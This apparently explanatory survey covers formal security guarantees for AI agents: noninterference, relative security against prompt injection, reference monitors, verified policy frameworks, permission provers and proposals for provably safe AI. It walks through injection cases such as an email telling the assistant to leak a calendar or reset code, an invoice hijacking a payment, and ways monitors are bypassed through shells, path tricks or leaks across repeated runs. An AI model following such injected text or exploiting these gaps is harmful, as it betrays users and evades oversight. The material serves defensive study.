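Suppose a program outputs "yes" half the time and otherwise never finishes when given one secret. With another secret, it outputs "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. These two behaviors are compatible, since the unfinished runs could all have ended in "no". Now suppose it outputs "yes" with probability 0.7 under one secret and "no" with probability 0.5 under the other. Any $\omega$ above both would need a total probability of at least 1.2, which is more than the maximum of 1, so a program that behaved this way would violate the theorem.

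Garby and colleagues also bound the leak by showing that the statistical distance between $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the compatible example, the distance and the bound are both 0.25. If the program always finishes, the bound is zero, so the observer learns nothing.

Even if each run leaks only one bit, an attacker who can cause repeated runs can collect many. Because CaMeL doesn't track its retry loop, a program can fail or succeed depending on one bit of a secret, then run again and reveal the next. LLMbda's loops are part of the language, so its tracking covers them. But it doesn't cover restarts by hand, so if Ines restarts a halted task herself, she can allow the same kind of repeated leak.

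The proof uses a second, imaginary way of running programs. Whenever a step's label rises above what the observer can see, this version skips the step and returns a dummy value. Garby and colleagues prove that this version produces every visible outcome at least as often as the real one does, and that its results don't depend on the hidden data. This gives a single $\omega$ that lies above both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The proof holds for every program in the language, whatever code the model returns.

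A further theorem shows that the interpreter produces exactly the outcomes that the mathematical definitions predict, provided the model draws each response independently, with fixed probabilities given the conversation so far.

### Endorsement

Noninterference is too strict for integrity as well as secrecy. Suppose the assistant must sort incoming emails and put each email's category in the subject line of the reply, but the tool for sending email requires a trusted subject. The category comes from an untrusted email, so the interpreter blocks every reply.

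The `endorse` operation changes the label's integrity part but not its confidentiality part, so $(U,\{B,C\})$ can become $(T,\{B,C\})$. In Garby and colleagues' example, the program first maps the model's answer to one of a few fixed categories. The sender of a hostile email can then choose among the categories but can't write the subject line. With $n$ categories, the sender controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

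Garby and colleagues prove that, even with endorsement, noninterference still holds for any observer who disregards integrity labels. Endorsement therefore cannot leak secrets, however the attacker chooses the untrusted inputs. The proof does not give the same protection for integrity.

This protection depends on keeping the endorsable part of a label separate from the protected part. The theorem holds for any division between the two, so it would still be true if a developer made the whole label endorsable, but it would no longer protect anything.

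The FIDES policy can make an exception for an untrusted value if the value's label marks it as a yes-or-no answer. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer then can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. An explicit `endorse` in the program is easier to find, but it may still be a mistake, since the planning model writes the endorsements in Randori's plans and could endorse too much.

The developer of the tools must also label each source correctly and put a check before every sensitive action. Like FIDES, LLMbda leaves timing out of its model. Neither theorem covers a plan based on a misunderstanding of the user's request.

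### Relative security

Dongol instead asks what prompt injection adds to the leaks an agent already has. The framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that make a plan before reading untrusted text. A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and a monitor allows or blocks each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. A pair of secrets leaks if the attacker can send the same input in two runs, one with each secret, and observe a difference. The agent is relatively secure if every pair that leaks from it also leaks from the reference agent when both start with the same memory and trusted inputs. The idea comes from research on processor flaws such as Spectre. That research compares a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs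 them in order.

In *Meeting Reply*, the user has authorized the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that isn't a meeting request but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model obeys. The agent is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine request. The definition allows this comparison because the attacker's input to the reference agent can differ from the input to the real one.

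In *Reset Code*, the assistant also holds a private password-reset code from another task, and the injected email asks for it too. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails.

*Tagged Branch* shows the leak that explicit secrecy does not rule out. The plan has a quarantined model answer a question about an email and the user's private notes, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so each message passes the label check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the notes, so that the number reveals something about them. The three properties differ in which of these cases they allow.

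| Property | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Tagged Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | fails | fails | fails |
| Explicit secrecy | fails | fails | passes |
| Relative security | passes | fails | fails |

Relative security gives the most useful verdicts here without requiring a release policy, but it has a serious weakness, which Dongol illustrates with a guessing game. The attacker sends a guess, and the plan replies whether it equals a secret. An injection then makes the agent send the whole secret, so the attacker learns all of it instead of the answer to one guess. The real agent still counts as secure, because the reference agent already lets the attacker distinguish any two possible secrets by guessing one of them.

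Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rules this out by requiring that the attacker's input to the reference agent not depend on the secrets.

### Approving a tool or a call

Many agents ask users to approve sensitive actions, and Dongol's examples show that the wording of the approval matters. In *Tool Approval*, the assistant repeatedly reads an email, waits for the user to approve a reply, and sends it. The approval allows the next message, whatever it contains. If an attacker's email tells the model to send private data, and the model obeys after the user approves her reply but before the plan sends it, the monitor lets the data through. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the user's own reply.

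In *Call Approval*, the user approves the exact text of the message, and the monitor allows an injected message only if it is identical to the approved reply. If the private data happens to equal that reply, the injected message goes out and the monitor refuses the planned one. If the data differs, the monitor refuses the injected message and allows the planned one. The recipient gets the same single message either way.

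The agent is therefore secure against what Dongol calls an event-level attacker, who sees the contents and order of messages. A step-level attacker, who also sees when each step happens, can notice that the reply arrived one step early and learn that the private data matches it. In practice, Ines should approve "pay €430 to this account" rather than "make a payment".

### The fence theorem

Dongol's main general result concerns a fence, which is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw certain tools once the agent reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool that an injection could call, takes effect at the first untrusted read, and no later input restores those tools, then the agent is relatively secure for every plan. The theorem has further conditions:

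- Each injection makes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. The contents of the injected call can depend on anything in the agent's memory.
- The attacker is event-level and can't see refused calls.
- The run is finite. For a loop that never ends, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

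The proof pairs each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it, and the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. The same argument also proves the stricter, uniform version of relative security.

If the plan closes the fence after reading the email but before reading a secret, an injected call can still run before the fence closes and send data left in memory from an earlier task. Loops can cause a similar problem. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent gets its sending tool back for a new task while an old hostile email is still in the model's context, and the model then follows the email's instructions. Clearing the context before restoring the tool prevents this.

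The condition of one call per injection also matters. If the injection is a small program whose changes to memory persist, it can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and a fence can't prevent that leak because the call belongs to the plan.

A monitor that refuses every tool call also passes the test. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent sends anything and there is no leak to compare. An agent that does nothing also satisfies noninterference, because it reveals nothing. A fence can block useful work without affecting the security result. If it covers the email tool, the assistant can't answer an email after reading it, but the test doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent can't answer either. Dongol notes that developers have to check separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

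A stricter monitor can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a secret to someone, and an injection makes the agent leak the same secret to that person through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent also reveals the secret to that person. If the developer then disables the email tool, the reference agent stops revealing the secret but the injected web request still does, so the agent is no longer relatively secure.

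Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL with the help of Claude Code, and Isabelle checked every proof. Because an AI system helped write the formal statements, Dongol also compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version.

The theorems depend on seven assumptions about deployment, including complete mediation. Another is that a fresh session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, which fails if an attacker's instruction survives in long-term memory. A third is that attackers can't write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't count as a trusted source.

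Dongol excludes side channels, multi-agent systems, and mistakes by the planner. Tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, are also out of scope. The ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after reading the previous result, is out of scope too because it has no plan fixed in advance for a reference agent to follow.

PlanTERS also leaves out hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. Suppose an injection in the fraudster's invoice makes the publishing firm's assistant send €400 to a new account. The invoice specifies the amount and the account, so the payment would look the same whatever secrets the firm held. Because the fraudster learns nothing from the payment, relative security does not count the theft as a leak.

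## Proofs that every action obeys a written policy

Paul's list of approved accounts would stop the €400 theft that relative security does not cover. The program checks the account on every payment, whether Ines, a fraudster or an error by the model prompted it. A rule like this applies to the action, so it can also stop harm that no attacker caused. But it works only if somebody can express the harm as a condition on actions.

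### Reference monitors

The reference monitor goes back to a 1972 report that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. The monitor stands between a program and everything the program can affect, and decides whether to allow each request before it takes effect. Anderson set three requirements: the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, every request must pass through it (complete mediation), and it must be small enough for people to analyse thoroughly.

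*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. The monitor keeps a state $s$, which records the information about the past needed to apply the policy. When the agent proposes a tool call $t$, the monitor holds the call and computes the state that would follow, $s' = \Delta(s,t)$. If the policy allows $s'$, the tool runs and $s'$ becomes the current state. Otherwise, the monitor discards $s'$ and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

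Suppose Paul corrects his limit to €500 per day. The state is now the day's total. After the printer's €430, the assistant tries to pay a courier €120. That would bring the total to €550, so the monitor blocks the payment and the total stays at €430. A payment of €60 would go through. But the monitor depends on $\Delta$ being right. If the bank adds a €15 fee to that €60 payment, the firm has spent €505 while the monitor's total is €490.

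### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it observes just the current run's actions so far and can intervene only by stopping the run.

The argument is short. If the monitor stops a run after some finite sequence of actions $p$, it must stop every run that begins with $p$, because at that moment they all look the same. It must also stop every run that breaks the policy, and it can only do so after finitely many actions. So if the monitor enforces policy $P$ exactly, then for every run $\tau$ that violates $P$,

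$$\exists\, p, \text{ a finite beginning of } \tau, \text{ such that } p\sigma \text{ violates } P \text{ for every continuation } \sigma.$$

This is the precise definition of a safety property. Paul's daily limit meets it, because no later action can undo the violation once the assistant has spent €550. "Pay every invoice eventually" doesn't meet it, because an assistant that has paid nothing so far might still pay tomorrow. Noninterference doesn't meet it either, because it compares two runs.

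The result holds in one direction only, because a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. For example, "Pay every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property that is violated if an invoice is still unpaid when the thirtieth day ends. A monitor can stop the assistant on day 30, but that leaves the invoice unpaid.

Schneider's limit also does not apply to tools that examine a program's text before it runs. The compilers in TACIT and ELBA can account for a branch that a particular run would skip, which a monitor of that run does not observe.

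### Rules about meaning

"Do not deceive the user" is hard to enforce for a different reason. A false statement occurs at an identifiable moment, so the rule could well be a safety property, but a monitor needs a test for deception that it can compute from the information it has.

Moon and Varshney call a rule boundary-enforceable if it has the form $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$. Here $s$ is the state before a step, $a$ is the action the model requested, $e$ is the resulting event at the system's boundary, such as a payment leaving for the bank, and $s'$ is the state afterwards. Two situations that match on all four must therefore get the same verdict.

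Suppose Ines asks on two different mornings whether any author has complained about late royalties. Both times, the assistant searches the mailbox and answers that nobody has. The mailbox contains two complaints on the first morning and none on the second, so only the first answer is false. If the monitor records only the tool calls and their arguments, its record is the same both times. A developer could add the emails to the state, but the rule would then need a formula for deciding whether an author who mentions "the usual wait for my statement" is complaining, and whether the assistant's answer denies it, and nobody has such a formula.

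"Do what was meant" has the same problem. If the assistant pays February's invoice again instead of March's, the request is still for €430 to the printer. The difference is in what Ines wanted. A ban on paying the same invoice number twice would stop that payment, but if the printer reissued the February invoice under a new number, the assistant could pay it twice without breaking the rule.

### From rules to a verified framework

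Several systems let developers write rules for agents and check the agents' actions against them at run time. In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Progent compares each tool call's name and arguments with a set of permissions, which can change as the task proceeds. VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as code, and verifies that code before the agent runs. Moon and Varshney object that such work leaves the agent framework unverified. The framework is the program that receives the model's requests and carries them out, so a bug there could let a forbidden action through however good the rules are.

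They therefore verify the framework. Their theorem concerns an abstract model $M$, which contains little besides the rules, and an operational model $I$, which follows the real program more closely. In both, an action $a$ in state $s$ produces an event $e$ and a new state $s'$, and a refused action produces an event with no effect.

The theorem has two premises. One is that $M$ obeys its policy $\Pi_M$ at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. Moon and Varshney call this abstract havoc safety, after the verification term for a value that could be anything. The other premise is that $I$ refines $M$, which requires a relation between the states of the two models with these properties:

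- The initial states are related.
- Whenever $I$ takes a step from a state related to one of $M$'s, $M$ can take a step with the same action that leads to a related state and produces a corresponding event.
- If $M$'s step satisfies $\Pi_M$, then $I$'s matching step satisfies its own policy, $\Pi_I$.

Given both premises, every run of $I$ satisfies

$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \quad \text{for every step } i,$$

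whatever chooses the actions. To prove this, take any run of $I$ and use the second premise to build a matching run of $M$ one step at a time, with the same actions. By the first premise, this run of $M$ obeys $\Pi_M$ throughout. The last property in the list then carries the result back to $I$.

Ordinary bugs show up when the verifier checks the refinement premise. Suppose the real payment program checks each payment only when it enters a queue, and a later addition lets the assistant amend queued payments. The assistant could queue €400, amend it to €4,000 and release it. In $M$, no payment above Paul's limit leaves, so $M$ has no event to match the €4,000 payment. The second property fails, and the verifier rejects the proof.

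### What the PocketFlow proof covers

PocketFlow's verified interface has four kinds of typed action. The three rules about the workspace folder, approved tools and the step limit apply to the events the framework emits. Dafny checks the proof and compiles the verified program to Python. When tests sent the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events in every case.

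Moon and Varshney had AI models write most of the formal material. Their pipeline reads the framework's source code, drafts the specification and the proof, and repairs the proof when Dafny rejects it. They ran it four times on two small agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the program. This is very little work for a refinement proof, but a proof of the wrong rule is useless, so machine-written rules need to be checked separately.

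The condition in the PocketFlow lemma is that each recorded path starts with the workspace's path. The path `/work/../private/contracts` starts with `/work`, but an operating system treats the two dots as "go up one folder" and opens a folder outside the workspace. The rule therefore confines the agent to the workspace only if some other part of the program rejects or simplifies such paths.

Dafny catches only one of Moon and Varshney's three sources of failure, a refinement that does not hold. It accepts a proof about the wrong policy, and it cannot detect an effect that bypasses the interface. Direct calls to Python functions, libraries in other languages and open network access can all bypass the interface and so break complete mediation.

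For this reason, Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which confines the whole process at the operating-system level. Engineers audit sandboxes but have not formally verified the ones in common use. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

They also argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on training, does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which already covers every action a model could request. It is less clearly true of the deployment, because a more capable model is more likely to find a bypass and can do more harm with the actions the policy permits.

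### What a shell command does to the guarantee

The proof's value depends on how narrow the interface is. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers a general shell, the guarantee "collapses" onto it. A shell runs any command the agent types, including commands that start other programs.

If a developer adds the shell to the list of approved tools, Dafny still accepts the proof and every tool call is still on the list, but the agent can now do almost anything without violating the policy. A single shell command can read files outside the workspace, delete the mailbox or contact the bank. The rule about file reads doesn't prevent the agent from reading files through the shell, because it applies only to the typed read action.

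A rule that checks only the text of each command is unreliable, because text is a poor guide to effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, so the rule must allow both or refuse both. A command that runs a script is even harder to judge, because its effects depend on what the script contains at the time.

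The Tether system runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and then decides whether to keep the results. A tracer records the command's requests to the operating system, and Tether infers from them a sequence of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy and tracks a confidentiality label for each file. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards them. A message can't be withdrawn once it has been sent, so a proxy holds each network request until the monitor has checked the actions so far.

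In the example, copying the inventory changes the report's label from public to sensitive, so the monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second. When Tether can't trace how data moved inside a script that reads one file and later writes another, it gives the second file the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing.

The proofs in Lean cover the monitor and the policy language. They show, for example, that adding a permissive rule can never override a required one, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. No proof covers the code that infers abstract actions from operating-system records. Sistla and colleagues tested that code by generating random chains of file operations, running them in many different ways and comparing the inferred results with the correct ones. The trusted base therefore includes the inference code, the tracer, the proxy and the Linux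 kernel. Tether can handle a shell, which PocketFlow's theorem can't usefully cover, but much more of Tether's assurance comes from testing.

On two benchmarks of coding agents, a single policy blocked every attack within Tether's scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that work through databases or background programs that Tether doesn't trace, although a policy can block all contact with those databases and programs. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow or access, which Sistla and colleagues think no formal guardrail could stop without also blocking useful work.

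### Policy provers

A monitor checks an action against the policy, and Moon and Varshney's theorem checks a framework against it, but somebody still has to work out what the policy allows. This is difficult when the policy contains dozens of rules with wildcards and exceptions. The guide *Policy Prover* gives as examples a read-only file system with a writable folder mounted inside it, and an approved list that a wildcard for port numbers makes far too permissive.

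A policy prover translates the policy into logic and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Amazon applied this method to cloud computing well before agents were common. Its Zelkova tool, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, can determine whether a customer's access policy lets any outsider read stored files. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) presents this work on Amazon's policies as a precursor of the prover in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes.

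In OpenShell, according to NVIDIA, a supervisor checks each outgoing request and can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service. The prover checks whether the permissions themselves stay within limits the operator has set. This matters for agents that run for days and keep asking for more access, because a person reviewing each request may miss what it adds to the agent's permissions.

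Suppose Paul lets the assistant fetch sales reports from a distributor's server. On the web, a `GET` request fetches something, while other methods, such as `DELETE`, can change it. His outer limit $B$ allows a request with method $m$ and path $p$ if

$$B(m,p):\quad m = \texttt{GET} \;\wedge\; p \text{ starts with } \texttt{/reports/}.$$

The assistant runs into a refusal and proposes a new permission $C$ that seems narrower, because it covers only one year:

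$$C(m,p):\quad p \text{ starts with } \texttt{/reports/2026/}.$$

The containment query asks whether $C$ allows any request that $B$ forbids:

$$\exists\, m, p:\quad C(m,p) \wedge \neg B(m,p).$$

Every path that starts with `/reports/2026/` also starts with `/reports/`, so a request that satisfies $C$ can violate $B$ only through its method, which $C$ does not restrict. The solver finds a solution such as `DELETE` with the path `/reports/2026/march`, and Paul can see that the proposal would let the assistant delete reports. If he adds $m = \texttt{GET}$ to $C$, a solution would need a method that both is and is not `GET`. The solver reports that none exists, which proves containment for all infinitely many possible paths.

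A contained permission can still be broader than the task requires. In *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, a draft change to OpenShell's code, the developer zredlined (2026) proposed a second check. The prover would work out what a permission adds to the existing ones and score the addition. A request for one exact path could fit within a small budget, while a broad wildcard would trigger a review.

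How much the policy language can express also matters, because with some languages the solver may never reach an answer. OpenShell is adopting Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). This means that an algorithm exists that always finishes with a correct yes or no.

The containment proof rules out only what Paul's outer limit forbids. That limit allows any path under `/reports/`, including one that ends with a paragraph from an author's contract. The assistant could send such a request, and the paragraph would appear in the distributor's server records. The proof would still be correct, because the limit allows the request.

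The query also considers one request at a time, while some harms take several steps. Tether can check a policy against sequences of any length. In one example from Sistla and colleagues, the labels run from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and the agent's context has a label $\mathcal{T}$ for the most confidential data it may have absorbed. They ask whether $\mathcal{T}$ can ever reach secret if it starts at sensitive or below. Only two abstract actions change $\mathcal{T}$: reading a resource and receiving data from the network. Each replaces $\mathcal{T}$ with the join $\mathcal{T} \sqcup \ell$, where $\ell$ is the label of the new data. The policy allows either action only if $\ell$ is at most sensitive, and the join of two such labels is also at most sensitive. This makes the condition on $\mathcal{T}$ an invariant, so no permitted sequence of actions can raise $\mathcal{T}$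 to secret.

### Bounds on the chance of a violation

Some policies depend on facts that nobody can establish with certainty, such as whether a document contains personal data. A developer can have a classifier estimate the probability and treat anything above 50% as a yes. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example of how this fails. An agent is about to send an outside service a text that draws on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message contains protected information and a 25% chance that the other does. Both estimates are below the threshold, so the monitor lets the agent send the text. But the chance that at least one message contains protected information is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%.

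Their monitor keeps the probabilities and computes an upper bound on the chance that the agent's actions so far, together with the proposed one, violate the policy. It refuses the action if the bound is too high. The guarantee changes from "no violation occurs" to

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{violation}) \le r,$$

where $r$ is the highest risk that the operator accepts.

In their main example, an agent removes confidential details from file $a$, joins the result to file $b$ and sends everything to an outside company. The chance that $a$ is sensitive is 0.9, the chance that $b$ is sensitive is 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. A leak occurs if $a$ is sensitive and the tool fails, or if $b$ is sensitive. If these facts are independent, the first route has probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the total is

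$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272.$$

But the tool might fail precisely on the kind of detail that $a$ contains. In the worst case, every failure happens when $a$ is sensitive, so the first route has probability 0.1. The two routes might also never coincide, in which case their probabilities simply add up:

$$\min(0.9,\, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.$$

A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block this message under the worst-case calculation but send it under the calculation that assumes independence. The two estimates can differ by much more. If the agent runs the removal tool twice on the same file, the second run will probably miss any name the first one missed, so the chance that both fail may still be 10%. Assuming independence would put it at $0.1^2$, or 1%.

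Finding the exact worst case requires a variable for every combination of facts. With 40 facts there are about a trillion combinations, too many to compute with while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so this method may block some actions that are safe enough, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

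The bound depends on the error rates used to calculate it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest running each tool on examples with known answers and calculating a confidence limit on its error rate. If a removal tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%. This figure applies only if the test documents resemble those the agent will handle, and even then the method gives too low a limit up to 5% of the time. For the bound to hold, the rules for how each command passes sensitive data along must also be correct.

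The number of violations also depends on how many tasks the agent runs. An operator who accepts a 1% risk per task and runs a thousand tasks a day could see ten violations a day even if the guarantee holds.

The most demanding assumption is that attackers can't influence the tools' errors. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this could hold if the tools process only trusted input or can withstand deliberate manipulation, but they don't test whether it does. Prompt injection makes the assumption doubtful, since the attacker often writes the text that the classifier reads. If an attacker could word file $a$ so that the removal tool failed with probability 1 instead of 0.1, the worst-case chance of a leak would rise from 30% to 100%.

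## Proposals to prove safety against a model of the world

A bound on the chance of a leak concerns only what the agent does with data. None of the theorems so far covers the consequences of its actions. For example, every payment can follow Paul's rule and the firm can still run out of money for wages. Some researchers want to prove claims about consequences too, by adding a mathematical description of the world to the proof's assumptions.

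### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of such proposals by three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

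In the formal version, the AI system is a policy $\pi$, which turns past observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because sometimes nobody knows the right probabilities. The specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, for example

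$$\psi(\pi, m) \ge 0.999.$$

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. The theorem therefore assumes that the model is accurate, which is usually its largest assumption.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety-critical AI needs provable safety guarantees because testers can miss a failure that an adversary later finds. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

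### Two claims about one payment

Suppose Ines asks the assistant to pay a $40 licence fee to a photo library. One claim to prove is that the payment is under $50 and goes to a listed account:

$$x \in K \;\wedge\; n < 50.$$

The program needs only the account $x$, the amount $n$ and the list $K$, all of which it has before the money leaves.

The other claim is that the payment does not harm Ines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining harm with a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine each one from its causes. Changing one variable and recomputing the rest shows what would have happened otherwise. Each outcome $o$ has a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, and a default utility $d$ represents what is normal in the situation. An action that leads to outcome $o$ causes harm if $u(o) < d$ and some alternative action would have led to an outcome $o'$ with $u(o') > u(o)$.

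Say the firm's account holds $1,000, wages of $980 go out on Monday, and a distributor has promised to pay the firm $500 before then. If the assistant pays the library now, $960 remains. The utility is then 1 if the distributor pays on time, since everyone gets their money, and 0.3 if the distributor is late, since the wages bounce. If the assistant had waited until Tuesday, the wages would have gone through but the licence would have lapsed for a few days, with utility 0.9. With $d = 0.8$, the payment causes harm if and only if the distributor is late.

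The world model therefore has to include the balance, the coming debits and the distributor's habits. For a general claim of no harm, it also has to represent whether the firm owes the fee, whether the library will supply the pictures, and what the staff do if their wages are late. Somebody must supply the utilities and decide how many months ahead to look. The choice of default also matters, because with $d = 0.2$ the bounced wages would not count as harm.

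If the distributor is late 5% of the time, the payment has a 5% chance of causing harm. If nobody trusts that figure, the model can allow the distributor to be either late or on time without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then check both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and intelligibly, so they propose this approach for human behaviour. The verifier could not certify this payment, because it causes harm if the distributor is late.

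They also suggest using a conservative condition, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Paul could require that the balance after any payment cover all debits due in the next 30 days. The proof becomes easy again and no longer involves the distributor. But the condition would block this payment even if the distributor was going to pay on time. It also protects only against bounced debits, so the assistant could still buy a licence that Ines doesn't need. In effect, Paul has replaced the claim about harm with another rule about actions, which also needs an accurate list of debits as input.

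### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a selection of their levels.

| World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in training | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 2: a standard set of tests |
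| 3: causal models fully audited by human experts | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 4: models verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

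They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much a finite search has left unchecked.

Paul's original rule does very well on two of these scales. Given its assumptions about the program, it holds whatever the bank or the suppliers do, which puts its world model at level 5, and its proof is a few lines long, which puts its verification at level 10. But its specification is only at level 3. Proving that payments do no harm would require a higher-level specification, and the world model would then have to drop to something like level 3, with experts auditing a model of the firm's finances and the people it deals with.

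### The case for proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful hardware to run only code that carries a proof of its own compliance, and dangerous devices to act only after secure hardware has checked that the action meets a formal rule. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus, the design software, the processors running it and the DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety at each stage. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the checker. This is attractive because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A complete checker for the Metamath proof language takes about 300 lines of Python.

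They expect that most of the deployed code will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Other tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add. An automated method turned the network into Python, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

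Their argument that no other path is safe starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some model violates it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find the violation. The argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely. It is weaker for a laboratory or a city, because the violating model may be a situation that the axioms allow but that could never occur. In that case, the lack of a proof may show only that the description is incomplete.

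### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The fullest critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a symbolic description of the physical world that is precise enough to support strong guarantees. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars also lack a proof that their cars won't crash, though they have strong reasons to want one.

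Part of the dispute is about physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replies that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models based on it. Another commenter objects that the links between levels of physical description are mostly missing. Nobody has used quantum field theory to derive how water freezes without relying on observations of real water to guide the approximations, and engineers overbuild to allow for effects they can't model. The payment example suggests that fundamental physics is not the main difficulty for agents, since a theory of particles wouldn't help Ines predict when the distributor will pay.

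Safety is harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

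A critic of Dickson's post replies that the proposal was much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make specific pathogens, which would require a list of sequences and a reliable way to match them. But elsewhere in the paper they propose verifying that any given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection is strong against this broader proposal but mostly doesn't apply to the narrower one. However, a machine that checks a list would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

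Social harms are also hard to specify formally. Whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Even software behavior can be too open-ended to specify. One commenter on Dickson's post asks how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. The proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

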